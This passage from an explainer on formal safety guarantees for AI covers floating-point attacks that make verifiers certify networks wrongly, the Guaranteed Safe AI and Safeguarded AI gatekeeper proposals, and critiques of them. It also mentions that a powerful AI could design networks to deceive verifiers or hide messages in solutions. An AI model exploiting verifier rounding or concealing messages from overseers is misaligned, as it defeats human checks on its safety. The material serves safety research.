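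If thick fog makes a safe position and an unsafe one look identical, any function of the image gives both the same value, even if the image model is perfect. *Latent Safety Filters* traces the failure of some certificates to this problem, in which an encoder maps too wide a range of states to one representation.

### Rounding errors in verifiers

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of operations can change the answer. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. A network that computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 therefore gets 0 if it works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first.

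*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantees. The attack constructs adversarial images, which are altered to make a network give a wrong answer, for networks trained on the MNIST and CIFAR10 image datasets. It can also make the bound-propagation verifier CROWN give wrong results if the attacker can change the network's architecture or weights.

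A verifier can round its bounds outward to guarantee they contain the exact output, but the deployed network doesn't compute the exact output. In the example above, the exact answer is 1, and a correct bound around 1 can still exclude the 0 that the deployed network produces. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of the computer's operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that bounding the computer's actual output takes much more computation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for the kind of bounds grid verifiers use. Another remedy is to use networks that compute only with whole numbers.

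For an ordinary controller, rounding is probably a smaller concern than errors in the model of the system. If a unit adds 128 terms whose absolute values total 100, rounding in single precision changes the result by at most about 0.0008, while the margin in the pendulum example is 0.05. Rounding is a greater risk if the network's supplier wants to deceive the verifier, or if a powerful AI system designs the network.

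### Proposals for more general AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes safety guarantees for much more capable AI systems. It combines three parts:

- A world model predicts what happens as a result of the AI's outputs.
- A safety specification defines which results are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

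For the pendulum, f and the noise distribution are the world model. The unsafe set and the required probability are part of the specification. The paper discusses proof certificates in general terms and doesn't name barrier certificates or supermartingales.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the original thesis of a £59 million programme of the same name at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It lists barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales among the useful kinds of proof. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", in which advanced AI models would help to write a world model for humans to audit, then search for a proof that a controller is safe in that model. The controller would enter service only if a small, trusted program accepted the proof. As a stretch goal, the thesis proposed software to ensure that the deployed network computes exactly the verified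 function, which would address the rounding problem.

In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, calls neural certificates "a promising alternative approach" where ordinary proofs may be infeasible, for example for a neural network that controls a power grid. Ammann argues that AI can do the hard work of finding a certificate, and that checking one takes far less work.

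The experiments with neural certificates don't support that claim for systems with many state variables, because the computation needed to check the final candidate grows exponentially with the number of variables. The claim fits the proof logs of logical solvers better, because these spell out every step of the argument. A neural certificate doesn't include such an argument, so an AI system would also have to supply a proof that the certificate's conditions hold at every state, and that proof could be extremely long.

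### Is an adequate world model possible?

Critics mainly object that nobody can write a good enough world model or specification. Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the internal design of the onboard software but not the physical landing. Other critics doubt that a formal specification can capture what people mean by harm, particularly in new situations.

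Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. It can bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. A model this cautious would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

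Ammann suggests specifying which states to avoid instead of formalising everything people value. A runtime monitor could compare the world model with incoming data and switch to a backup controller if the two disagree. With black-box Simplex, the verifier would need to show only that the backup can still recover the system, which isn't easy unless the backup's behaviour is predictable.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls the idea of sound and useful approximations "risible" and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitoring is weak, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor tests that model. The objection to approximations is more serious, because a model is certain to be correct only if it allows for large errors, and the pendulum example shows how quickly such errors use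 up a certificate's margin.

In another comment, a critic asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, since the proposal is meant for AI systems that might manipulate people. Ammann's post offers a partial defence. If the verifier also proves that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only provide it or withhold it, so it can't hide a message in the solution. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on individual people's choices. It suits fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much valuable work falls in such fields.

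### Safeguarded AI turns to software

The programme has since moved away from learned controllers for physical systems. ARIA cancelled development of the machine learning part of the gatekeeper and moved the £18 million reserved for it to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the required abilities would probably arrive without this work.

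ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the agency also dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects will run to completion. ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed a further proposal deadline of 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

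ARIA lists Mirco Giacobbe's "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic" among the projects it funds within the programme. Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees* describes a project by Giacobbe on verification with proof certificates, with £1,168,007 in ARIA funding.

The world-model objection is weaker for software because engineers can precisely describe the code and hardware that determine a program's behaviour. Success with software would therefore be only limited evidence that the approach works for physical systems. Ammann's thesis includes a plan to extend the work to cyber-physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.
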